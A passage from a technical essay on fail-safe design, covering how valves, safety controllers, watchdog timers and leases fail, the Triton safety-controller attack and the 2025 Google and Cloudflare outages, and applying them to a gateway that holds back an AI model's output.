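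Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, instead of launching before the missiles arrived. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Perimeter would wait for signs of an actual explosion, which are harder to mistake. But its sensors could still be wrong, and a mistaken launch would be far worse than stopping a train unnecessarily.

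### Valves and safety standards in process plants

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants choose a safe state for each valve. In many of these valves, compressed air pushes against a spring. If the spring closes the valve when air pressure is lost, the valve is fail-closed, which suits a furnace's fuel line. A fail-open valve, which the spring opens, suits the cooling water for a vessel whose contents could overheat. Losing air pressure can then both shut off the fuel and turn on the cooling. A motor-driven valve without a spring usually stays where it is when the power fails, as Unit 1's inner valves did.

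A valve on a cooling line can protect the plant by failing open, which keeps coolant flowing, even though a gateway that failed open would let model output through unchecked. Engineers therefore have to identify the hazard a valve controls before deciding how it should fail.

Two international standards set out how to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown must be. IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers identify a hazard and estimate how often it would cause an accident without the protection, and the company decides how often it can tolerate one. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would rise high enough to rupture it once in 10 years, and the company will accept one rupture in 1,000 years. The protection may then fail on no more than 1 in 100 of the occasions when the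 pressure rises that high.

The standards group these targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For protections that act only occasionally, SIL 1 covers an average failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01, and each higher level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The target applies to the whole chain of sensor, controller and valve, so a reliable controller cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

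A dangerous failure often stays hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it. Suppose one channel, the complete chain from sensor to valve, fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, which is a 0.02 chance in any year. If technicians test it once a year, a fault will have existed for about six months on average before they find it. The chance that the channel is out of order at a random moment is therefore about 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. Testing twice as often would halve this chance.

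This arithmetic leaves out mistakes in specifying, building and changing the equipment, which the standards also address. The Waterfall pedal would have passed a calculation based on worn or broken parts, because its fault was in the design. IEC 61511 therefore covers the whole life of a safety system, from hazard analysis to maintenance and modification.

### Voting between channels

Plant designers often install several channels and choose how many must signal a shutdown before the plant stops. Suppose each channel independently has a 0.01 chance of failing to act when needed.

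If each channel independently has a 0.01 probability of failing, the protection depends on how many channels must agree to stop the plant. When either of two channels can stop it, the protection fails only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. When both must agree, one failure is enough to prevent a stop, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. When two of three must agree, the protection fails if at least two fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

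These figures slightly understate the risk if technicians test all the channels on the same day, because the chance of a hidden fault then rises in every channel at the same time until the next test. With the yearly test described above, the average for two channels is about 0.00013 rather than 0.0001. Testing the channels on different dates reduces the difference.

These arrangements rank in the opposite order for spurious stops. Suppose each channel also has a 0.01 chance of sending a false stop signal in any week, faults are independent, and technicians repair them at the end of the week. If either of two channels can stop the plant, there would be about one spurious stop a year. If stopping the plant requires signals from both channels, there would be one in about 190 years. If it requires signals from two out of three, there would be one in about 65 years.

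| Arrangement | Dangerous failure when needed, independent faults only | Same, with a 5 percent common-cause share | Spurious stop in a week, independent faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two can stop the plant | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it protects well against both missed and unnecessary shutdowns. It requires a third set of equipment, but it also lets technicians take one channel out for testing while the other two keep protecting the plant.

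### Common-cause failure

The third column of the table no longer assumes that channels fail independently. Engineers often estimate common-cause failure by assuming that a fixed share of each channel's failures will disable every channel at once. If that share is 5 percent and each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing, the probability of a common-cause failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. For two channels that can each stop the plant, this is five times the 0.0001 probability that both fail independently.

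Adding more copies then achieves little. With three channels, any one of which could stop the plant, the probability of independent faults disabling all three would be only 0.000001, but the total probability of failure would still be about 0.0005. Halving the common-cause share of the two-channel system would reduce its total from about 0.0006 to 0.00035. A designer would therefore gain more by separating the two channels or making them different than by adding a third.

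At Fukushima, the flood was the common cause. Two of the plant's emergency generators were in a separate building and stayed dry, but the flood reached the electrical room in its basement, so they could not deliver power. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying electricity.

Even de-energise-to-trip equipment can fail this way. In February 1983, at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, a correct automatic signal cut the current to the devices that should have opened two reactor trip breakers, but both devices stuck. The reactor kept running until an operator tripped it by hand about half a minute later. The manual command also energised a second coil in each breaker, which opened it. The regulator then required plants of this kind to use the second coil for automatic trips too. The backup worked because it opened the breaker when current was applied rather than removed, so one sticking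 mechanism did not disable both.

Criterion 22 of the US rules calls for this kind of diversity where practical. The introduction to the criteria, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, treats several failures with one cause as a single failure, which a plant must be able to withstand. But it lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that the criteria do not yet fully address.

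Software makes the problem harder because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. An unusual input that triggers a bug in one channel will probably trigger it in the others, so the common-cause share for that fault is close to 100 percent. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, has written guidance on systematic failures in important digital safety equipment. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, listed ways digital safety systems can fail, but warned that particular systems might have other, unidentified ones. They concluded that the list might not help decide whether a system was safe enough. These are reasons to be cautious about a 5 percent estimate for software, including for a gateway that runs three copies of one classifier.

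### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders tampered with the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric, each with three processors that run the same program and compare results. The intruders took over a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, then used malware now called Triton to put their own code into them. A key switch on each controller could have blocked the change, but staff had left it in the position that allows programming.

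The new code failed a check between the processors, so the affected controllers went into their safe state and shut down part of the plant. The shutdown led the owner to call in investigators, who found the malware. FireEye, the security company that published the first detailed account that December, judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. With control of the safety system, they could have prevented it from responding and then pushed the process into a dangerous condition.

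Having three processors did not keep the intruders out, because one workstation could change the program on all of them. The attack was exposed because a controller stops the plant when its processors disagree. If the controllers had ignored the mismatch to keep production going, the tampering might have stayed hidden until a real emergency. But the same rule helps an intruder who only wants to halt production, since even clumsy tampering will trigger a shutdown.

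According to US prosecutors, Triton caused two emergency shutdowns, and the August shutdown that exposed the malware was the second. The prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian research institute over the attack in an indictment made public in 2022. After the first shutdown, in June 2017, engineers reportedly looked for an ordinary equipment fault and found no sign of an attack. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its network, and they had about two more months to work on the safety controllers.

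## Watchdog timers, leases and default denial in computing

The safety controllers at the Saudi plant shut down when their processors disagreed, because they could no longer confirm that their program was sound. Computer security has had a similar rule since the 1960s, under which a system refuses access unless it has an explicit reason to grant it.

### Refusing by default

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Users start with no access, and the system grants it only under listed conditions. The alternative is to allow everything and list the exceptions.

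Default denial is safer partly because it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the bank's chat assistant can look up a balance or change a postal address. If an engineer leaves the balance look-up off a list of permitted functions, customers will complain the same morning. But if the bank lists forbidden functions instead and the engineer forgets to include the address change, nobody may notice until someone uses it to redirect a customer's post. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the designers of a large system will overlook some items, so it is safer to deny access to those items by default.

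The same reasoning applies to a check that crashes. If a gateway's verdict starts as "block" and changes only on an explicit "allow", the gateway will hold the text even after faults that no programmer anticipated. If the verdict starts as "allow", the same faults release the text, and customers have no reason to report them.

People notice a wrong refusal quickly only if they use the function often, and their complaints create pressure to remove the protection as well as to repair it. Saltzer and Schroeder also count denial of use as a security violation, along with unauthorised reading and unauthorised changes, and give deliberately crashing a system as one example. A gateway that blocks when its classifier crashes prevents an unauthorised release, but it also lets anyone who can crash the classifier cut off every customer. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings rather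 than absolute rules.

### The reference monitor

Default denial achieves little if output can reach the customer by another route. Glaser later chaired a panel that advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do.

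A reference monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can change it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know whether it works in every case.

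Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. The operating system itself, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the size requirement for a monitor. Teams hired to break in had also succeeded repeatedly. Anderson did not think such teams could prove a system secure, because a team that fails to break in may have missed flaws.

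Model gateways meet these requirements unevenly. PayPal's applications cannot easily bypass its gateway because they never hold the model provider's key. Uber's classifier is far too large to test completely, so engineers cannot verify that every verdict is right. But the code that holds text until it receives an explicit "allow" can be a few dozen lines, kept separate from the classifier, so engineers can verify that no text passes without a verdict.

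Anderson's design assumes that the hardware works properly or tolerates faults. It leaves open what should happen when the machinery doing the checking stops.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown, usually run in hardware, that resets the processor if the program hangs and stops restarting the countdown. The loss of the Clementine spacecraft's asteroid mission shows why the countdown should be separate from the program. According to Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (2011), Clementine had spent two months mapping the Moon when its processor met an arithmetic error on 7 May 1994. The processor had handled about 3,000 such errors before, but this time it apparently hung with one or more thrusters firing. The designers had set a time limit on thruster firings, but the limit was in software on the same processor, so it hung too. Controllers sent software resets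 for 20 minutes without effect. By the time a hardware reset closed the valves, the spacecraft was spinning 80 times a minute and had almost no fuel. The processor had a built-in watchdog timer, but the project had left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. The software team later regretted this decision, but noted that a simple watchdog might have missed the fault.

A watchdog can miss a fault when the wrong piece of software restarts it. Many processors have a timer that regularly interrupts the main program to run a short routine. Putting the watchdog's restart command in that routine is convenient, but Koopman (2010), in *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers*, warns that the routine can keep running, and so keep restarting the watchdog on time, after the main program has hung.

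Windowed watchdogs catch some faults of this kind by rejecting timer restarts that come too early as well as those that come too late. Ganssle recommends them because a crashed program that still runs usually speeds up or slows down, so its signals fall outside the permitted window. They do not help when a timer routine sends the signals, because those arrive exactly on schedule. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes a further development, challenge-response watchdogs, which send the program a question and accept only the correct answer. A bare timer signal is then not enough, but the part of the program that computes the answer may still run after another part has stopped.

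The more general remedy is to restart the watchdog only when the work has been done. In the method that Koopman's later *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) describes for programs with several tasks, each task sets a flag when it finishes a round of work. A small routine restarts the watchdog only if every flag is set, then clears them all. If one task stops, its flag stays unset and the watchdog runs out. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* allows a timer routine to restart the watchdog on the same condition. Checking only the lowest-priority task is not enough, because that task gets more processor time and runs more regularly when a higher-priority task stops.

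This fault came up in litigation over Toyota cars that had allegedly accelerated by themselves. *Toyota's killer firmware*, a trade article, claims that only a timer routine restarted the watchdog in the throttle computer, and that one task handled all the fail-safes. If so, the watchdog might not have detected that this task had stopped. A rebuttal of the plaintiffs' account, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), argues that the throttle would probably have been at idle when the task supposedly stopped, so the driver could have halted the car by braking. The rebuttal does not refute the criticism of the watchdog.

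If a task should run every 5 milliseconds and the watchdog's countdown is 800 milliseconds, the task can be 795 milliseconds late before the watchdog acts. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* therefore recommends using the shortest practical countdown and ensuring that the system stays safe even if any combination of tasks stops for that long. To set a gateway's countdown, the company has to decide how much unsupervised output it can accept.

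Some of Koopman's readers objected that watchdogs encourage careless programming because resets hide mistakes. He replied that engineers should treat even one watchdog timeout as a serious failure of their process. The objection has some merit when nobody records the resets. Ganssle describes a product with a wiring fault that crashed its software up to several thousand times a second. The watchdog reset it each time, so users noticed only that the product became sluggish over time.

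Designers must also decide what happens when the countdown expires. A reset restores service fastest, but a permanent shutdown may be better if someone needs to inspect the system first. Ganssle was present when a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays crashed. The watchdog closed the lead shutter, and the head of engineering put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed program was still executing code, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter. A latch that only a person could release would have kept it closed.

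Spacecraft also carry command-loss timers, which run for days or weeks and restart with each command from Earth. If a timer runs out, the spacecraft starts a stored sequence, which typically switches to a backup receiver or turns an antenna towards Earth. Shutting down would make the loss of contact permanent, so the safe response to silence is to try to restore contact.

### Leases

A watchdog timer usually sits beside the processor it monitors, but a gateway and its control layer may run on different machines, and the network between them can fail while both are working. Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) dealt with a similar problem in file storage. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them each time, but a workstation might keep using its copy after someone had changed the original.

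During a lease's fixed term, the server allows changes to a file only if the workstation holding the lease approves them. In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation fetches a program with a 10-second lease. It can run its own copy without contacting the server during those 10 seconds, but after that it has to check with the server first. If someone installs a new version in the meantime, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change. Because the term is fixed, both machines can treat the permission as ended without exchanging a message.

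The workstation has to stop using its copy slightly before the server's 10 seconds are up, because the server started counting first. Gray and Cheriton calculate the usable time as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the lease length at the server, m_prop is the time the message spends travelling, m_proc is the time each machine needs to process it, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If the message takes 50 milliseconds in all and the clocks may differ by 100, a 10-second lease is usable for 9.85 seconds.

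Only some clock faults are dangerous. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may allow a change too early. If the workstation's clock runs slow, the workstation may keep using an old copy after the lease has ended. A slow server clock ends the lease too late at the server, and a fast workstation clock ends it too soon at the workstation, but these faults cause only extra messages and waiting.

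Gray and Cheriton found that short leases added little server traffic. They modelled file use on V, an experimental operating system, and checked the model against a recording of real use by one workstation. For files that only one workstation used, a 10-second lease reduced the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to 10 percent of what it would be if the workstation checked with the server every time. Total server traffic fell by 27 percent, to within 4.5 percent of the level with leases that never expired. They thought 10 to 30 seconds was still adequate on slower networks.

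The Andrew file system shows the risk of permission without an expiry date. In its later version, a workstation could use its copy of a file until the server sent word of a change. If the server could not reach the workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation might keep using old data. A check every 10 minutes limited how long this could last. A kill switch on model output has the same weakness, because a network fault can keep the stop command from reaching the gateway, whereas a lease runs out even if the gateway is cut off.

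### A lease for model output

A gateway can use a lease to decide whether it may release output at all. It releases text only while the lease is valid, and only a control layer that has just passed a health test may renew it. In outline:

```
# Gateway, at startup
lease_ends = 0

# Gateway, once a second, without waiting for earlier replies
asked_at = steady_clock()
number = new_random_number()
send_renewal_request(number)

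# Gateway, when a reply arrives
if signature_is_valid(reply) and reply.number == number:
    lease_ends = max(lease_ends, asked_at + 3.1 seconds)

# Gateway, for every piece of output
if steady_clock() < lease_ends:
    release(piece)
else:
    withhold(piece)

# Control layer, for every renewal request
if every_required_part_passes_a_test_now():
    send_signed_reply(number)
```

The gateway stores each request's number with its sending time, so it can match replies that arrive out of order. It starts without a lease, so after a restart it releases nothing until a renewal arrives. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

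The code that releases the text also checks whether the lease has ended, because a separate timer meant to close the gateway could hang and leave it open, as happened with Clementine's thruster limit. The code must use a clock that only counts forwards, because an administrator or an automatic correction can set an ordinary system clock back and lengthen the lease.

The lease starts when the gateway sends its request, not when the reply arrives. A reply that takes five seconds grants nothing, because its lease has already ended. The random number prevents an attacker from using a recorded reply to extend a later lease.

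The health test has to exercise the components that do the real work, or the control layer will repeat the mistake of resetting a watchdog from a timer routine. The test could send the classifier one harmless passage and one forbidden passage and require the right verdict on each. The passages should vary so that cached verdicts can't pass the test after the classifier has stopped. The test could also write an entry to the log and read it back, confirm that the gateway has the current rules, and check when a supervisor last responded. If any check fails, the control layer sends no renewal.

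A lease works only if the gateway stops when the lease expires. Gray and Cheriton exclude faults in which a machine behaves arbitrarily, and an intruder who controls the gateway could delete the time check. One partial defence is to give the gateway a key from the model provider that expires with the lease. After expiry, the provider refuses new requests, though a reply already under way might still finish.

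### How much output escapes

Suppose the control layer stops working at time D. The last renewal must have answered a request that the gateway sent at or before D. If the lease length is L, the lease therefore ends no later than D + L on an accurate clock. A slow clock at the gateway can add an error ε. Text that the gateway released just before expiry may still be travelling to the customer, which adds a further delay d. At a rate of r tokens a second, the customer can receive at most

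r × (L + ε + d)

tokens after the control layer stops.

If the gateway requests renewal every second and stops after three missed renewals, L is about three seconds. At 50 tokens a second, about 150 tokens escape. The code above uses 3.1 seconds so that the third reply has time to arrive. Adding a clock error of 0.01 seconds and 0.1 seconds of text in transit brings the total to about 160 tokens. This worst case occurs when the control layer stops just after granting a renewal. If it stops just before the next renewal is due, only about 100 tokens escape.

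These figures are for one reply. PayPal's gateway handles about 140 million tokens a minute. A gateway releasing output at that rate would let through about 7 million tokens in three seconds.

The bound also holds only if the control layer runs its tests again for each renewal. If it accepts older evidence, the age of that evidence adds to the total. A bank that requires supervisors to confirm their presence every hour could release output for an hour after the last confirmation, however short the lease is. On one continuous stream, that would be 180,000 tokens.

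### How often a lease stops output unnecessarily

Networks sometimes lose messages when nothing else is wrong. Suppose 1 percent of renewals are lost, independently of one another. There are 86,400 renewals a day, and the chance that a given three in a row are all lost is 0.01³, or one in a million. The expected number of spurious stops is therefore 86,400 × 0.000001, or about 0.09 a day, which is about one every 12 days. Stopping after two misses instead would halt output one second sooner and let 50 fewer tokens through, but it would cause 100 times as many spurious stops, 86,400 × 0.0001, or about 9 a day.

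Real losses are correlated, because whatever delays one renewal usually delays the next. A congested network link holds up everything that crosses it, a restarting switch loses every message until it is ready again, and a control layer that pauses to free memory cannot answer anything until it resumes. Suppose only 1 percent of lost renewals come from faults like these, with each fault lasting five seconds. That is about 9 lost renewals a day, in roughly two bursts, each outlasting a three-second lease.

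| Missed renewals before output stops | Tokens that escape, before allowances | Spurious stops a day, independent losses | Spurious stops a day, 1 percent of losses in five-second bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.0009 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 300 | Almost none | 0.03 |

With these bursts, the three-miss rule causes about 20 times as many spurious stops as the independent calculation predicts. Allowing four misses instead of three barely helps, because a five-second burst exceeds both limits. The designer has to allow six misses, and so accept 300 tokens, before the number of spurious stops falls substantially.

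Sending renewals more often does not avoid this choice, because it protects against independent losses but not against outages longer than the lease. With a renewal every half-second and the same three-second lease, six in a row must fail to cause a spurious stop. Independent losses would do that about once in 16,000 years, but a five-second burst of losses would do it every time. A team should therefore measure how long its outages last, as well as the average loss rate, before it sets the length of a lease.

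### Slow processes and dead ones

The gateway could avoid many spurious stops if it could tell whether the control layer had crashed or was only slow to answer. Unless something guarantees a maximum delay, the gateway cannot be certain which has happened, however long it waits. If it waits 10 seconds, the reply may take 11.

Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) concerns asynchronous systems, in which there is no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation takes. Earlier researchers had proved that no fixed procedure can guarantee that programs in such a system will reach agreement if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg showed that the programs can reach agreement using failure detectors that make mistakes, as long as the mistakes stay within certain limits.

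In the detector they outline, every process regularly sends the others a message to show it is running. If a process's message is late, the others add that process to a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, they remove the process from the list and wait longer for it next time. A program designed this way may stop making progress when the detectors make too many mistakes, but it will not reach a wrong result.

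A gateway with a lease behaves similarly, since a false alarm about the control layer only withholds output. But the gateway cannot keep lengthening its time limit after each mistake, because a longer lease lets more text through when the control layer has stopped. The designer has to choose a maximum lease length and accept the false stops that remain.

Chandra and Toueg also describe Isis, a system that forces a wrongly suspected process to crash, which makes the suspicion true and lets the other processes rely on it. The gateway takes a less drastic step and treats a slow control layer as a dead one. This is reasonable because a control layer that takes 10 seconds to answer a health test is not supervising a three-second stretch of text. Engineers repairing the control layer still need to know whether it is slow or crashed, since a slow service may need more capacity and a crashed one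 needs restarting.

### Leases and approval of each item

A gateway can also require a separate approval for every item, as Uber's does when it holds each reply for a verdict. Gray and Cheriton treat a system that checks with the server on every use as having a lease of zero length. Approval of each item is therefore the strictest possible lease in duration, and if the classifier crashes, there is no interval in which 150 tokens can be released.

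But an approval usually shows only that the classifier examined that block, whereas a lease can also depend on the supervisors, the log and the age of the rules.

| Fault | Approval of each item | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier crashes | Output stops at once | Output stops when the lease ends |
| Supervisors are absent | Output continues | Output stops once the last confirmation is too old and the lease ends |
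| Logging service stops | Output continues | Output stops when the lease ends |
| Rules are out of date | Output continues under the old rules | Output stops when the lease ends |
| Classifier gives wrong verdicts | Output continues | Output continues unless a test passage reveals the fault |

A lease also limits how long fail-stale behaviour can last. When the control layer issues urgent new rules, it can stop renewing the lease of any gateway that still has the old ones. After one lease length, plus the allowance for clock error, no gateway is releasing text under the old rules, not even one that the control layer cannot reach. However, a faulty rule file can stop every gateway that fails to load it.

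Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. They are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed. This is a reason to be careful about replacing approval with a lease, which is also a remembered decision, although its expiry limits how long an outdated decision can stay in force.

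Designers can require both an "allow" for each block and a valid lease. This resembles another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys. If the control layer stops but the classifier keeps working, the 150 tokens that escape will at least have passed the classifier. The lease adds little load. A thousand simultaneous replies at 50 tokens a second produce 250 blocks of 200 tokens to check every second, while the lease needs only one renewal a second for the whole gateway. The drawback is lower availability, since either mechanism can now stop good output.

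The case for individual approval is strongest when the model can act as well as write. A customer can ignore 150 stray tokens once the bank sends a correction, but an assistant with access to payments can empty an account in much less than three seconds. Each payment therefore needs its own approval, whatever the length of the bank's lease.

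## Cloud gateways and the case for failing open

A service that needs an approval for every item goes down whenever its approval check does. Cloud operators have long dealt with this problem, because requests to a large online service usually pass through programs that check the sender's identity, permissions or spending limit. Some of their software has a setting for what happens when such a check stops working. After large outages in 2025, Google and Cloudflare both promised to let more traffic through when a check breaks.

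### The failure setting in Envoy and Kubernetes

Envoy, the proxy that PayPal's gateway runs on, has a filter that asks a separate service whether to let each request through. According to Envoy's *External Authorization*, the filter waits 200 milliseconds for an answer unless the operator changes the limit. If the service returns an error or can't be reached, Envoy lets the request through when the `failure_mode_allow` setting is true and refuses it when the setting is false. The code comments on pkg.go.dev give the default as false, so Envoy fails closed unless an operator decides otherwise. A classifier built on a language model may need longer than 200 milliseconds, and Envoy would then refuse requests by default just because the classifier was slow.

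When the check fails under the closed setting, Envoy normally sends the code "403 Forbidden", according to Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)*. A genuine refusal produces the same code, so the sender can't tell the two apart, but the operator can because Envoy keeps separate counts of refusals, errors and requests let through after an error. An operator who chooses the open setting should watch the last count.

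Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, has a similar setting. Its central server can call outside checks, known as admission webhooks, before it creates or changes anything in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, each webhook has a `failurePolicy`. If the webhook returns an error or takes too long, `Fail` rejects the request and `Ignore` lets it continue. By default, the policy is `Fail` and the time limit is 10 seconds.

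Add-on suppliers can override this default. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of running programs to match demand, registered its webhooks with `Ignore` in version 2.13, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*. An operator who knew only the Kubernetes default would have expected `Fail`.

Some Kubernetes webhooks alter a request, for example by filling in a missing value, while others only accept or reject it. *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, from the Kubernetes project, advises operators to let the altering kind fail open and to have a separate check inspect the final result. If the altering webhook is down, requests that already comply still go through, and the final check rejects the rest. If the bank used a tool to remove account numbers from its assistant's replies, that tool could also fail open, provided a later, fail-closed check blocked any reply that still contained one.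 Most replies contain no account numbers, so most customers would not notice if the tool went down.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 a fault in a program called Service Control disrupted Google's cloud services around the world, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google runs Service Control in every region to check that each API request (a request from one program to another) has permission and is within the sender's quota, or usage limit. The program can also check identity, billing status and past abuse in the same call, according to Google Cloud's *Admission Control*.

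Google had added a new quota check on 29 May. It released the code region by region to expose faults before they spread, but the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change happened during the release, so the new code was never tested. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and copies reached every region within seconds. Service Control tried to use a value that wasn't there and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

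Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within 10. They applied the new check's kill switch everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they read, so one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. GitLab, a software development platform that uses Google Cloud, was disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). The outage also took down Google's public status page, which delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour.

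Requests stopped because the new code lacked error handling, and a fault in one check crashed the program that also handled permissions. Google had not decided that requests should stop when a quota check failed. Google Cloud's documentation for developers treats quota and permission checks differently. Programs that request quota "must fail-open" on server errors, and Google may send them false errors to make sure they don't depend on the quota service. Google advises developers to reuse each permission check result for 60 seconds if feasible, and for much longer if Service Control returns errors, which is a form of fail-stale.

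After the outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests could continue when one check failed. Failing open is easy to justify for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour mainly uses extra computing capacity, but it is much harder to justify for permissions, where it could expose private data. Google did not specify in its report whether the promise covers both kinds of check.

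### Cloudflare's outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, blocks attacks and passes on the remaining traffic. One module in its proxy scores each request for signs of a bot, and website owners can write rules that block requests based on the score. The scoring model relies on a file of "features", the traits it uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes because bot operators change their methods quickly.

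On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. The newer version of the proxy had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors received error pages.

At first, only part of the database had the change, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time. They restored most traffic at 14:30 UTC by distributing an earlier version of the file. The report's timeline implies an outage of about three hours, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, put it at about two hours and ten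 minutes.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which received the same file and kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers without bot rules saw no effect, but those who blocked bots also turned away real visitors. To fail open, the proxy had to both keep running and assign a score that customers' rules would accept. Similarly, a model gateway that fills in a risk score when its classifier crashes fails open only if its rules accept that score.

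Other Cloudflare products failed in different ways during the outage. Access, which controls logins to customers' applications, blocked most new logins, and nobody whose login failed reached an application. People already logged in could continue. The email security product lost one source of information about senders and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, which had no critical effect on customers. Both results seem reasonable, since admitting a stranger is usually worse than locking out an employee for a few hours, and a little extra spam is better than no mail.

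A kill switch triggered the second outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a new vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off with a kill switch for firewall rules. They had used the switch before, but never on a rule that ran another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but because of a bug that had existed for years, later code failed when it tried to read the rule's missing results.

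The kill switch took effect across the network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests). This time the older proxy failed and the newer one kept working. Having two versions limited the damage in both outages, much as using different designs protects a plant against common-cause failure. But Cloudflare had both only because it was moving customers from the older proxy to the newer one.

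Neither outage resulted from a decision to fail closed. Cloudflare described the behaviour as "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". The outages are good evidence of how much harm stopping traffic can do, but weaker evidence against stopping it deliberately. A team that had chosen to fail closed could have stopped only the requests that needed the check, and kept a way for engineers to get in and fix it.

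### Checks that block their own repair

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, which slowed its engineers during both outages. In November, customers who were not already logged in to their control panel could not change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also down.

A fail-closed webhook can cause the same trouble in a Kubernetes cluster. If two webhooks must each approve the other's start-up and both go down, neither can restart. Cisco warns that one failed webhook request can keep Kubernetes' own components from starting and eventually bring down the whole cluster.

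The usual remedy is to exempt whatever the repair depends on. Kubernetes operators can exclude parts of the cluster from a webhook, or give certain people a "break glass" permission to skip it. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup access routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees had practised using them. An intruder could steal a break-glass credential, so a company has to restrict and record its use.

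An output gateway should be easier to repair than Cloudflare's network, because engineers can read its logs and restart its classifier without any model output. This advantage disappears if they rely on an AI assistant to diagnose faults and the assistant's replies pass through the broken gateway.

### Old data first

In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished changing how its products fail. Where possible, they now use the last configuration known to work. Otherwise, whether they fail open or closed depends on whether reduced service is better than none, and Cloudflare's teams have reviewed each case in advance. If the faulty bot file appeared again, the proxy would reject it and keep the old one, or let traffic through if it had no old file.

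A bot file that is an hour old is still useful, so failing stale does little harm here. But the proxy needs a good copy to return to and a way to detect bad new data. A size check would have caught the November file, and a check for blank fields would have caught Google's policy. The December change would have been harder to catch, because the instruction to turn off the testing tool was valid and the fault was in the code that carried it out.

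Releasing changes gradually can catch faults of this kind. Cloudflare now sends most internal configuration changes to a small part of its network first and reverses them automatically if errors rise. This also delays urgent protections. Cloudflare had built its fast system partly to keep up with attackers, but decided after the outages that near-instant changes were rarely necessary. A company that runs a model gateway must similarly decide how quickly to release a protection when it learns of a new way to trick its model.

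### Hours down and hours unchecked

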